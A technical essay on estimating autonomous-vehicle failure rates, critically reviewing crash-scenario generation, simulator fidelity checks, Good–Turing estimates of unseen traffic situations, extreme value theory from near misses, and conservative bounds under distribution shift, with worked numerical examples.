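Recordings contain few dangerous moments, and learned models may represent them even less. In *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), the baseline traffic model underrepresents rare dangerous cases because it keeps only the six most likely patterns from its training. Its simulated traffic still had collisions in 1.7 to 4.5 per cent of runs that started from real German motorway scenes. At a rate of two crashes per million miles, each run would have to cover about 8,500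 vehicle miles to produce collisions in 1.7 per cent of runs. If the runs are much shorter, the model produces too many crashes overall and too few of the kinds that occur in reality. The paper's own generator deliberately raises the collision rate further, so its output is useful for hard tests but should not be averaged to estimate a failure rate.

Real crash records can make simulated crashes more realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticises generators whose drivers keep behaving aggressively, never take emergency action or move in physically implausible ways. Its system, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that resemble the current traffic scene and uses them to guide the simulated vehicles through four stages: forming an intention, noticing the risk, responding and colliding. Crash records help to estimate how a crash unfolds,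 but they don't show how often the same situation ends without one, so that probability has to come from another source.

Dashcam videos widen the range of places and situations that can be simulated. Ghosh and colleagues reconstructed work zones by matching the videos with Google Street View images of known location. In a test on nuScenes, the typical error in the car's path was within 10 centimetres, although the whole scene could be 3 to 9 metres out of place on the map. The scenes don't show how often a car meets a work zone.

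The same reconstructions can help generate camera images. Ghosh and colleagues added their depth estimates to an existing image generator and improved its scores for visual similarity by up to 19 per cent. Visual similarity is the wrong test for estimating a failure rate, because a neural network may react to details that people ignore. Innes and Ramamoorthy propose a more relevant condition, that perception in the simulator should be as accurate as real perception in the same situations. Engineers could test this by running one detector on real and generated images of the same scenes and comparing the misses object by object, but they would have few real images of rare conditions.

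### The shifted power law

Traffic simulators fitted to ordinary driving rarely produce realistic crash rates, according to *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*. The paper attributes this to the common assumption that drivers' deviations from expected behaviour follow a normal distribution, which makes extreme deviations almost impossible. It proposes a shifted power law instead.

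A neural network first predicts a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with a standard deviation for the prediction. The researchers divide the actual error by this standard deviation to get a normalised deviation. Let δ be the probability that its size exceeds σ. The shifted power law is

σ = a(δᵏ − 1), or equivalently δ = (1 + σ/a)^(1/k),

where a is a positive scale and k is a negative number that determines how slowly the tail falls. For Waymo's cars, the fitted values are a = 4.111 and k = −0.230. The formula then puts about 3 per cent of deviations beyond five predicted standard deviations and 0.5 per cent beyond ten. A normal distribution puts fewer than one in a million beyond five.

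The data come from human drivers in Germany, the United States and China, and from automated vehicles in the United States and Europe, though several of the "automated" datasets cover ordinary cars with adaptive cruise control. The shifted power law fits the data closely, with an average R² (the share of variation that the curve explains) of about 0.97 and a lowest value of 0.741. For deviations beyond five standard deviations, the ratio of the observed share to the predicted share, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, averaged 0.88 for the shifted power law and about 71,000 for the normal distribution. Two other heavy-tailed curves, the Laplace and Student's t distributions, underestimated the tail by factors of roughly 4 to 27.

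Part of the normal distribution's poor result seems to come from the neural network. For one set of cruise-control recordings, the fitted power law puts about a fifth of deviations beyond five predicted standard deviations. If the predicted averages and standard deviations were right, no distribution could have more than 4 per cent that far out. The network must therefore have underestimated the spread in that dataset, and a wider normal curve would have fitted better.

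The crash comparison is also weaker evidence than it appears. Simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles with the normal distribution and 3.1 crashes per million miles with the power law. The paper reports that the power-law rate does not differ significantly from the rate in American crash statistics, about 2 per million miles. But its test statistic implies that the power-law rate is based on only about four crashes in 1.3 million miles, which is compatible with any rate from about 0.9 to 8 per million. The comparison also sets simulated German motorways against crash statistics from American roads.

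The power law is a better starting point than the normal distribution for simulating sudden braking or cut-ins, but the crash rates agree too roughly to confirm the power law's extreme tail.

### Comparing a simulator with the road

Even with the right operating distribution, a simulated car may fail more or less often than a real one. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called risk estimation fidelity. A simulator meets the criterion if its estimate of the failure probability differs from the road estimate by less than ε, with a probability greater than 1 − α:

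P(|simulated estimate − road estimate| < ε) > 1 − α.

In their illustration, the "failure" is a near miss, ε is 0.02 and the required probability is 0.95. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones. The estimates are 0.034 and 0.0225, so they differ by 0.0115. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2,000) ≈ 0.0088.

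If the difference is normally distributed with this mean and spread, the probability that it is smaller than 0.02 is about 0.83, so the simulator fails the criterion.

| Simulated near misses | Estimate | Probability of a difference below 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 2,000 | 0.0225 | 0.83 |
| 102 of 4,000 | 0.0255 | 0.91 |
| 58 of 2,000, improved simulator | 0.0290 | just over 0.95 |

More simulation helps less than the second row suggests. The 500 road scenarios account for about 86 per cent of the variance, and more simulation does not reduce that part. The probability rose to 0.91 mainly because the second batch happened to contain more near misses. If the share of near misses had stayed the same, the probability would have reached only 0.84.

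Zhao and colleagues then run the improved simulator 50,000 times and get a near-miss probability of 0.0283, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.0269 to 0.0298. This interval applies to the simulator. The road data alone are compatible with a probability from about 0.018 to 0.050, and the fidelity criterion allows the two estimates to differ by up to 0.02. An assessor who quotes the narrow interval as the car's rate on the road would claim more precision than the 500 road scenarios support.

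Agreement on near misses is also weak evidence of agreement on rare failures. The invented vehicle fails in about 3 × 10⁻⁷ of scenarios, so a tolerance of 0.02 is more than 60,000 times its failure rate. If the team counted crashes instead of near misses, it would almost certainly find none in 500 road scenarios, and a simulator in which the car can never crash would match that result perfectly. Zhao and colleagues accept that a faulty simulator can pass this kind of test when the sample is small, and they regard a failed comparison as more informative than a passed one.

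A tighter tolerance would not solve the problem, because near misses and rare failures can have different causes. Most near misses might come from cars cutting in too closely, which a simulator can reproduce well without modelling how smoke affects a lidar. Matching totals can also hide errors that cancel out, such as too many simulated near misses with cars and too few with pedestrians. Even for a single cause, a simulator with the wrong tyre grip may produce the right number of close stops but the wrong number of collisions.

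To compare crash rates directly, the team would need to observe ten failures of the invented vehicle, which would take about 33 million road scenarios, or 17 million miles. With that much road data, it could estimate the failure rate and would hardly need the simulator. Zhao and colleagues therefore want to combine such comparisons with evidence about the simulator's physical models and the quality of its development, but they leave the method to future work.

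## Extrapolating to conditions and crashes not yet seen

A simulator can only reproduce conditions that somebody has put into it. Road recordings provide some evidence about conditions and crashes not yet seen. Good–Turing estimation uses the conditions that appear only once in the recordings to estimate how often a vehicle will meet a new one, and extreme value theory uses near misses to estimate how often the vehicle will crash.

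### Kinds seen exactly once

Suppose engineers sort 10,000 independent traffic encounters into kinds, such as "cyclist overtaking in rain", and 40 of the kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share, the total probability of all kinds that have not appeared, is

kinds seen once ÷ observations = 40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.004.

About one future encounter in 250 should therefore belong to a kind missing from the data. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

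The estimate works because any of the 10,000 encounters could equally well have come last. If one is removed, the other 9,999 lack its kind only if that kind appeared once, which is true of 40 encounters. The chance of meeting a new kind after 9,999 encounters is therefore about 0.004. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, note that the estimate is exactly right on average for a sample with one observation removed.

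The algebra gives the same result. A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n observations with probability n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n and summing over all kinds gives the average Good–Turing estimate, Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The true unseen share averages Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ, because a kind counts towards it only if it appears in none of the n observations. For rare kinds the two sums are almost equal, and they never differ by more than 1/n, or 0.0001 in the example. The calculation does not require knowing the number of kinds or their probabilities.

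Chance variation matters more than this small bias. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that for large samples the average squared error is about

(1/n) · [2Φ₂/n + (Φ₁/n)(1 − Φ₁/n)],

where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. If 20 kinds appeared twice in the example, the typical error is about 0.0009, and the unseen share probably lies between 0.002 and 0.006.

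A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is much weaker. In the worst case, the squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is about 0.62/n, which means a typical error of 0.008 after 10,000 encounters. No other estimator can guarantee a typical error much below 0.005, which is still more than the estimate. Lee and Böhme use a search algorithm to construct estimators from the sample that have about 80 per cent of Good–Turing's squared error. In the example, that would reduce the typical error from 0.0009 to 0.0008.

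### From an unseen share to a failure rate

The unseen share is the weight of the "everything else" class in a scenario-based calculation. Suppose engineers knew that the vehicle fails in exactly half of its encounters with unseen kinds. Those kinds would then contribute 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.002 failures per encounter, with a typical error of 0.00045. If the target is one failure in a million encounters, that error is 450 times the target.

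If a dataset contains no kind of encounter seen exactly once, the estimated unseen share is zero, but this is weak evidence that no kinds are missing. A single missing kind with a probability of 3/n has a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in n observations, so 10,000 encounters cannot rule out an unseen share of 0.0003. If the system fails in half of unseen encounters, meeting the target of one failure in a million encounters requires an unseen share below two in a million. Ruling out even one missing kind of that size takes 1.5 million encounters. Driving through 3 million encounters without a failure would demonstrate the same target, so estimating the unseen share instead saves at most half the driving.

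The engineers would need even fewer encounters if the vehicle rarely failed on unseen kinds. If it failed on one in 100 of them, the unseen share could be as high as 0.0001, and the minimum would fall to 30,000 encounters. But the engineers would need evidence for that failure probability, and they can't measure it because they have no encounters with unseen kinds.

### What counts as a kind

The estimated unseen share depends on how finely engineers divide encounters into kinds. The same 10,000 encounters can produce almost any estimate, each correct for its own definition of a kind. If engineers sort the encounters into a dozen manoeuvres, every kind will probably appear many times and the estimate will be zero. If they add weather, lighting and type of road user, 40 kinds might appear once, which gives an estimate of 0.004. If they also record coat colours and distances to the nearest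 centimetre, nearly every encounter will be unique and the estimate will be close to 1.

Changing the definition of a kind of encounter moves failures between the seen and unseen parts of the calculation. If encounters are sorted into a dozen manoeuvres, a pedestrian in smoke counts as another pedestrian crossing the road, so the danger is counted under a kind already seen. If they are sorted very finely, most unseen kinds involve harmless differences, such as a new coat colour, and their average failure probability is close to the ordinary one. The best definition would group encounters in which the vehicle behaves the same way, but nobody knows in advance which encounters those are for a neural network.

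The count also depends on the observations being independent. If the car saves three clips of every encounter, the 40 rare kinds appear three times each, no kind appears once, and the estimate falls from 0.004 to zero. A similar problem arises when a fleet drives through one fire and records smoke a hundred times. Engineers can reduce the problem by counting each encounter, fire or storm once, but this leaves them with far fewer observations.

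Drift causes an error that recounting the old data cannot fix. If a company launches delivery robots after the recordings end, and they appear in one encounter in 500, the unseen share rises by 0.002, but the old data would not show the increase.

### Have engineers collected enough scenarios?

Some researchers use a related calculation to decide when to stop collecting data. It comes from the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random coupons a person must draw to get at least one of every type. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the HighD recordings of German motorways. A neural network sorted three-second scenes with up to nine vehicles into 64, 128 or 253 categories by the vehicles' positions and speeds.

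The researchers then added an imaginary new category with a chosen probability. They simulated random draws until every category, including the imaginary one, had appeared, and recorded how many draws were enough in 95 per cent of the simulations.

| Probability of the new category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 scenes | 29,986 | 35,773 |
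| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The network's training data contained 9,841 scenes. If a new category makes up one in 1,000 scenes, that is enough with 64 categories but far too few with 128. An earlier study of artificial data had found that the number of categories made no difference. Roßberg and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the many rare categories in real traffic, which take as long to collect as the new one. With 128 categories, for example, the number of scenes needed is about three times 9,841, as it would be for a category seen once in the training data.

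Part of this increase arises because the test measures how large a fresh dataset must be to contain all the known categories again. Engineers who already have those categories only need enough data to reveal a new one. That takes about 3,000 scenes if the new category has a probability of one in 1,000, however many categories there are. In the bottom row, the new category is so rare that it determines the result, so all three figures are close to 300,000 and differ mainly because of noise in the simulation.

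A more serious limitation is that the network assigns every scene to the nearest of its existing categories, as it would even with an overturned trailer, so the new category exists only in the calculation. The recordings also contain no camera images. The researchers balanced them so that about a third of the scenes came before a lane change to the left, a third before one to the right and a third before neither, so the category frequencies don't match those of a real motorway.

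Roßberg and colleagues also have no reliable way to choose the number of categories. Adding categories made the scenes within each one more alike but barely improved the network's predictions of whether a car would change lanes.

Even a perfect test like this can miss a heavy tail. Suppose 1,000 kinds of encounter each have a probability of one in a million, and engineers collect 300,000 independent encounters. Any given kind with a probability of one in 100,000 has a 95 per cent chance of appearing, so the data would look complete at that level. Yet each of the 1,000 rarer kinds has a 74 per cent chance of being missing, and together the missing ones have a probability of about 0.00074. The Good–Turing method would detect this, because it estimates the total probability of the missing kinds by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of encounters. About 222 of the rarer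 kinds would appear exactly once, and 222 ÷ 300,000 is also 0.00074.

Betschinske and colleagues found no accepted threshold for how complete a scenario collection must be. They also note that some ways of gathering data will never reach full coverage, however long they continue. For example, a fleet that avoids roadworks will not encounter any by driving another million miles on the same routes.

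### Blind-spot mass

Seeing a kind once is rarely enough to measure how well a system handles it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore propose estimating the total probability of all states that appear fewer than τ times in the data:

Bₙ(τ) = Σ P(x), summed over all states x seen fewer than τ times.

With τ = 1, this is the unseen share. A higher τ also includes states that are present but have too few examples.

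The paper's data are movement recordings from wearable sensors and the main diagnoses from 275 hospital admissions, not driving records. In both cases, about 95 per cent of the probability fell in states seen fewer than five times. Pal and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that such blind spots are a general property of deployed machine learning, but it depends heavily on how finely they sorted the data. When they used sensor tilt and movement intensity to divide one set of movement recordings more finely, from 14 states to 44 and then 78, the blind-spot mass rose each time. With only 275 admissions and detailed diagnosis codes, few codes could have appeared five times anyway.

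The paper presents its method as an application of Good–Turing, but it calculates the reported results from raw frequencies, which give every unseen state a probability of zero. The difference can be large. In the example with 40 kinds seen once and 20 seen twice, raw frequencies put the share of kinds seen fewer than two times at 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.004. The Good–Turing estimate adds the unseen kinds and corrects the probability of those seen once:

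(40 + 2 × 20) ÷ 10,000 = 0.008.

The wearable data also violate the assumption of independence, since each five-second window in the public dataset shares half its length with the next.

Pal and colleagues relate blind-spot mass to performance by splitting a system's overall accuracy into its accuracy on well-supported states and its accuracy on poorly supported ones, each weighted by its share. A failure rate can be split the same way. Blind-spot mass limits overall performance only if the system's accuracy on the poorly supported states is known, and a network may handle many of those states well because they resemble common ones. The measure is more useful to a driving company as a guide to where it needs more data.

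### From near misses to collisions

Extreme value theory uses how dangerous each encounter was, which Good–Turing ignores because it uses only the names of the conditions. Civil engineers developed such methods to design structures like sea walls, where they have to plan for the next hundred years using ten years of water levels. In traffic, analysts replace the water level with a measure of danger, and the top of the wall with the point of collision.

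They choose a threshold u for the measure X and keep only the events above it. If the threshold is high enough, the generalised Pareto distribution describes the sizes of these events well under fairly general conditions:

P(X > x, given X > u) = [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes how far events typically go beyond the threshold, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail falls. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ). If it is positive, extreme events are more common than that, and if it is negative, the curve ends at a maximum of u + σ/|ξ|. If c is the value at which a collision occurs, the predicted collision rate is

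(events above u per kilometre) × [1 + ξ(c − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

A common danger measure is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if neither changed its motion. Smaller values are more dangerous, so analysts reverse the sign before fitting the curve. However, the measure doesn't account for how hard a car must brake to avoid the collision. With one second to collision, a car closing in on a slower one at 2 metres per second needs to brake at 1 m/s², but at 20 metres per second it needs to brake at 10 m/s², more than most cars can manage even on a dry road.

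The brake threat number avoids this problem by dividing the braking a car needs by the braking it can achieve. At a value of 1, braking can only just prevent the collision. In 2016, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson compared a measure based on the collision with one based on the point when it becomes inevitable, and found the second more robust. Åsljung and Fredriksson confirm in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* that the choice of measure strongly affects the collision rate inferred from the same data.

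### A field test of 250,000 kilometres

Daniel Åsljung developed the method at Chalmers University of Technology with Volvo Cars and its software partners, and described it in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (2017). The car's sensors record surrounding vehicles, and software calculates the danger measure from their positions and speeds. The analyst then selects the most dangerous events, fits the curve to them and extends it to the value at which a collision becomes unavoidable.

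In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson used extreme value theory to predict a collision rate from a field test of 250,000 kilometres. Human drivers were at the wheel so that the researchers could compare the predicted rate with an estimate from crash statistics, and they judged it reasonable. They conclude that the method can predict collision rates from data without collisions, though the study covers only rear-end collisions.

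In the hypothetical country used earlier for emergency braking, human drivers have one rear-end collision every 2 million miles. At that rate, they would have 0.08 collisions on average in 250,000 kilometres. A failure-free test at 95 per cent confidence would need about 39 times that distance. The reduction in driving is large, but "reasonable" is a loose standard, as a hypothetical fleet illustrates.

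Suppose a fleet drives 250,000 kilometres and records 200 events in which the brake threat number exceeds 0.5, by 0.07 on average. Several curves match both the number of events and the average excess.

| Shape ξ | Typical size of the worst event | Predicted distance per collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 430,000 km |
| 0 | 0.87 | 1.6 million km |
| −0.1 | 0.82 | 44 million km |
| −0.2 | 0.77 | no collisions |

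The first three curves would produce similar data, but their predictions differ by a factor of about 100. With 200 events, the standard error of ξ is roughly 0.07, so an analyst whose best estimate is zero could not rule out 0.1 or −0.1. The last curve ends at a brake threat number of 0.92, so it predicts that the cars will never collide.

A lower threshold would provide more events and a narrower range, but it would also include ordinary braking, which may follow a different curve. Åsljung's thesis recommends the lowest threshold at which the curve still fits well, but notes that finding it often relies on experience. The thesis also compares several automatic ways to fit the curve. All worked well, but those that gave more weight to the most extreme events could lead to different conclusions.

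### Evidence since the field test

Later work has extended the method to more data and more roads. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) applied the brake threat number to field data from Volvo cars. They chose the threshold by optimising several criteria at once and calculated an average time between failures, with confidence intervals. Such intervals account for the limited number of near misses, but only a comparison with real crashes could show whether the curve holds beyond the worst event in the data.

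*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of danger measures, describes two studies by Anis and colleagues that use perception data from automated vehicles. One estimated crash risk in real time on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. It calculated time to collision in two dimensions so that it could include conflicts from the side as well as from behind. The other extended the approach to whole road corridors and added near misses with roadside structures. The review presents the results as statistical estimates of crash risk and reports no comparison with later crashes on those roads.

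The best evidence that near misses can predict collisions therefore still comes from human drivers and one type of crash. Betschinske and colleagues consider the method very promising because its results matched traffic statistics but required much less driving. They mainly doubt whether its mathematical conditions hold for a given system and danger measure. One condition is that all the events come from the same distribution, which is not true of a record that combines dry summers, icy winters and several software versions.

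Engineers can also extrapolate the behaviour of traffic without considering how the vehicle responds. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) fits a generalised Pareto curve to the speeds of cars that cut in, as a fraction of the speed of the car behind. Cut-ins at less than 81 per cent of that speed should occur about once in ten hours, and those at less than 42 per cent about once in 100 hours. Like the shifted power law, this method works only for quantities that somebody has measured, so engineers could make an estimate for dense smoke from records of light smoke, but not from records of clear air.

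### Failures without a near miss

Both methods extrapolate by assuming that unseen cases resemble the rarest observed ones. Good–Turing doesn't need this assumption to estimate the unseen share, but engineers need it if they use the failure rate on kinds seen once to estimate the failure rate on unseen kinds.

They can partly test it by collecting another 10,000 encounters. If the estimate of 0.004 is right, about 40 of these should belong to kinds missing from the first set. A count of 120 would suggest that traffic has changed or that the first encounters were not independent. How often the vehicle fails in these 40 encounters also gives some direct evidence about unfamiliar kinds. But 40 encounters without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of 7 per cent, and the kinds still missing after 20,000 encounters may differ from those found in the second set.

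Extrapolating from near misses to collisions assumes that both have the same causes. This is plausible for human drivers, because a driver who looks away for one second brakes hard, and one who looks away for two may crash. It is also plausible for an automated car that detects an obstacle late. But a car that never detects the obstacle doesn't brake at all. Åsljung's thesis gives the example of a camera system that fails to classify a type of object that was missing from its training data. A car with this flaw may have no near miss before it crashes, like the simulated car that stops in good time for everything except a trailer on its side.

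Suppose near misses from late braking correctly predict one collision in 1.6 million kilometres for the hypothetical fleet, but the cars also hit a trailer that they fail to detect once per million kilometres. The true rate is then one collision in about 610,000 kilometres, 2.6 times the predicted rate. A test of 250,000 kilometres has a 78 per cent chance of encountering no such trailer, and nothing in its near misses would reveal the fault.

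Some perception errors do produce warning signs inside the software. Betschinske and colleagues describe proposals to measure how close an emergency braking system came to braking without cause, and to extrapolate from those measurements to actual false braking. This works because the system calculates the relevant values before it reacts wrongly. A missed trailer may leave no such trace, since the software can assign the same confidence to an empty road whether or not the road is actually empty.

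A pedestrian the car fails to detect can still step out of the way in time, but if the danger measure comes from the car's own perception, this near miss will not be recorded. Good–Turing has the same gap, because an object that the car never detects cannot count as a new kind. Roadside cameras, drones or people who review the raw video could find such cases. If ten undetected pedestrians narrowly escape for each one the car hits, engineers could use these near misses to estimate the collision rate with about a tenth of the driving needed when counting only collisions. They would still need to know that ratio, which depends on how quickly people notice that the car is not slowing down.

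## Bounds that allow for a wrong distribution

Extrapolating from near misses and rare encounters works only if future traffic resembles the recorded traffic. Engineers can instead assume a limit on how far the test distribution differs from real operating conditions, and calculate the highest failure rate possible within that limit. Conservative Bayesian inference similarly calculates the most pessimistic result consistent with an assessor's incomplete beliefs about the vehicle.

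### How far apart the two distributions can be

Let p(i) be the operating distribution and q(i) the test distribution. Their total variation distance, d, is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any one set of inputs. If λ_test is the failure rate under the test distribution, then

λ ≤ λ_test + d.

Turning q into p means moving a total probability of d from some inputs to others. The failure rate rises most, by exactly d, if all of that probability moves from inputs the vehicle always handles to inputs on which it always fails.

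Suppose a test of the invented vehicle matches its real driving but includes no smoke. The failure rate in the test is 10⁻⁷ per mile, and the distributions differ by one mile in a million, so the bound is 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. This is nearly twice the true rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷ because the bound allows for a failure in every smoky mile. If engineers could show that no condition makes the vehicle fail more than half the time, they could halve the second term, and the bound would equal the true rate.

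The bound holds even for conditions nobody has thought of, such as smoke, but it is useful only if d is known to be tiny. If the share of miles driven in rain is 10 percentage points higher in a new city, d is at least 0.1, and the bound allows one failure every ten miles. Showing that d is below one in a million is no easier than testing the failure rate itself, since either takes at least three million miles.

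Engineers also can't measure d by comparing scenario labels, because two towns with the same share of every label can differ in details such as the coats pedestrians wear.

Another way to limit the mismatch is by a ratio. If no input is more than c times as likely in operation as in the test, then

λ ≤ c · λ_test.

If the test includes smoke at half its real frequency, the tested rate is 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, c is 2 and this bound is 7 × 10⁻⁷, which is tighter than the total variation bound of 8.5 × 10⁻⁷. But if the test omits smoke, c is infinite and the bound is useless. Importance sampling has the same weakness, since it can't correct for an input that the simulator never produces.

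### The worst distribution in a set

Distributionally robust evaluation extends this idea to a set of operating distributions that engineers consider plausible. They calculate the failure rate under each and report the highest:

λ_worst = max Σ p(i) · f(i), over all distributions p in the set.

Suppose a car fails once per million miles in clear weather, three times in rain and ten times in fog, and its test miles were 90 per cent clear, 8 per cent rainy and 2 per cent foggy. Its average rate over the test miles is 1.34 failures per million miles.

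| Allowed change in the weather | Worst failures per million miles |
|---|---|
| None | 1.34 |
| No condition more than twice as common | 1.68 |
| Up to 5 per cent of miles move to another condition | 1.79 |
| Any mixture of the three | 10 |

The figure of 1.68 is well below twice the tested rate, because clear weather can't become twice as common when it already makes up 90 per cent of the miles. The worst case doubles the shares of fog and rain and reduces the share of clear weather to match.

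The set is hard to choose because the test data don't show how much future conditions may differ from them. Engineers could measure how much conditions have varied between past years or between cities, but the next city may differ more. The calculation also treats the three failure rates as exact and leaves out snow unless somebody adds it as a fourth condition.

### Bishop and Povyakalo's bound

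In practice, engineers have only a limited number of tests in each class, often with no failures. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out what failure probability such tests support when the operating distribution differs from the test distribution. Their example is the computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Testers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies on the one at Britain's Sizewell B power station to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000.

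Suppose the system passes nᵢ tests in each class i, and class i makes up a share pᵢ of operation. If its failure probabilities are θᵢ, the chance of a clean record is at most e^(−Σ nᵢ·θᵢ). For 95 per cent confidence, the analyst considers every combination of failure probabilities that would leave at least a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. All of these satisfy

Σ nᵢ·θᵢ ≤ ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.

The analyst then looks for the combination with the highest overall rate, Σ pᵢ·θᵢ. The sum of 3 works like a budget. Raising θᵢ uses up nᵢ of it and adds pᵢ to the failure rate, so the worst case spends the whole budget on the class with the largest pᵢ/nᵢ:

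λ ≤ 3 · max(pᵢ/nᵢ).

If the test shares match the operating shares, pᵢ/nᵢ equals 1/N in every class, where N is the total number of tests, and the bound is the ordinary failure-free 3/N. Otherwise the bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of a class's operating share to its test share, which is the ratio c applied to classes.

In the paper's numerical example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, one of which has only six tests. If each class's share of operation matches its share of the tests, the bound is 0.001. If the rare class's share of operation rises from 0.2 to 10.2 per cent, the bound rises to 0.051. The exact value is 0.040, which is lower because the formula is slightly too cautious when a class has few tests. Adding 300 tests in the rare class would reduce the worst case to little more than twice the original bound. Adding 300 in every class would keep the original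 bound valid if the share of any class rose by up to ten percentage points.

This strategy suits the invented vehicle. Suppose its engineers repair the smoke fault and then drive three million miles without a failure. Only about three of those miles are smoky, so the bound is 10⁻⁶ if smoke has its expected frequency but 10⁻⁵ if smoke is ten times as common. Adding just 27 staged runs in smoke would bring the total to 30 smoky miles and keep the bound at 10⁻⁶ in both cases.

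If engineers know only that no class exceeds a share p_max, they need 3·p_max/λ_target tests in every class. With 200 classes that each make up at most 1 per cent of driving, the total is twice what a matching test would need. If each class might make up to 10 per cent, the total is 20 times what a matching test would need.

A class with no tests uses none of the budget, so in the worst case the system always fails there. For the original vehicle, three million failure-free miles without smoke would give a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁶, made up of 10⁻⁶ for ordinary driving and 10⁻⁶ for smoke, but the bound includes the smoke term only if smoke is on the list of classes.

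Bishop and Povyakalo assume that the tests are independent, that no failures occur, and that the testers would notice any that did. Independence is plausible for a reactor's protection system, which returns to the same starting state after each shutdown. It is less plausible for a car, whose successive miles share the same weather, traffic and dirty lens. The bound also allows the proportions of the classes to change but assumes that the mix of conditions within each class stays the same, so 30 runs through thin artificial smoke are weak evidence of how a car will perform in dense wildfire smoke.

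*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes modelling the probability of each class of conditions and re-weighting existing test results to match. This corrects an estimate if the tests include failures. If they don't, the estimate is zero whatever the weights, and only a bound can show that a lightly tested class has become important.

*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) avoids a risk estimate of zero by assigning each class a risk of pᵢ/(nᵢ + 2) and recalculating it when the operating shares change. In the example with 3,000 tests, the total rises from 0.0016 to 0.014 when the rare class becomes more common. These are average risks under a standard prior, not upper bounds with 95 per cent confidence. They also indicate where to test next.

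### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference, unlike a confidence bound, uses what engineers knew before the test. They express that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. When a test has no failures, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which nobody can fully justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, considers every prior that fits them, and reports the least favourable result.

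Suppose an assessor has confidence a that the failure rate is at most p, where p is now a rate per mile and not a share of driving. The vehicle then drives n miles without a failure, and the assessor wants the least confidence that the rate is below a looser limit b. At a failure rate of x, the chance of a clean record is (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls as x rises. The least favourable prior therefore puts all of the confidence a at x = p, the highest rate that the belief allows. It puts the remaining 1 − a just above b, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as likely as possible. Bayes' theorem then gives

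least confidence = a(1 − p)ⁿ ÷ [a(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With a = 0.9, p = 10⁻⁸, b = 10⁻⁷ and n = 10 million, this is

0.9 × 0.905 ÷ (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 0.957.

The failure-free bound would require 30 million miles to support the same limit with 95 per cent confidence. The prior reduces the mileage needed because the assessor was already 90 per cent sure before any driving. Ten million miles reduced the doubt from 10 to 4.3 per cent. No amount of driving can support a claim that the rate is below p, because the stated belief allows a rate of exactly p.

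The least favourable prior also depends on the quantity being calculated. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against using the worst prior for one quantity to calculate another. After one million clean miles, for example, the prior that gives the highest average failure rate places the assessor's doubt at a rate of about 10⁻⁶ per mile. Using that prior to calculate confidence that the rate is no higher than b = 10⁻⁷ gives 0.96, but the worst prior for that confidence gives 0.91. The assessor would wrongly conclude that the vehicle had met a 95 per cent confidence requirement.

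### Evidence for the prior confidence

The result is very sensitive to a, the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁸. For each value of a, the table gives the failure-free miles needed for 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷.

| Prior confidence a | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57 million |
| 0.5 | 33 million |
| 0.8 | 17 million |
| 0.9 | 8.3 million |
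| 0.95 | none |

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing *a* on simulation, checks of the software, and the record of similar systems. They put most hope in a separate safety monitor, a simple program that stops the car when something goes wrong. It might not need machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods.

That is plausible for a vehicle that only has to stop for fixed obstacles in a mine. In city traffic, the monitor also has to recognise the danger, and stopping may be dangerous too. If the monitor uses the same lidar as the rest of the car, smoke can make both fail. A simulation without smoke doesn't help either, because the belief is about the rate in operation and so already depends on the operating distribution.

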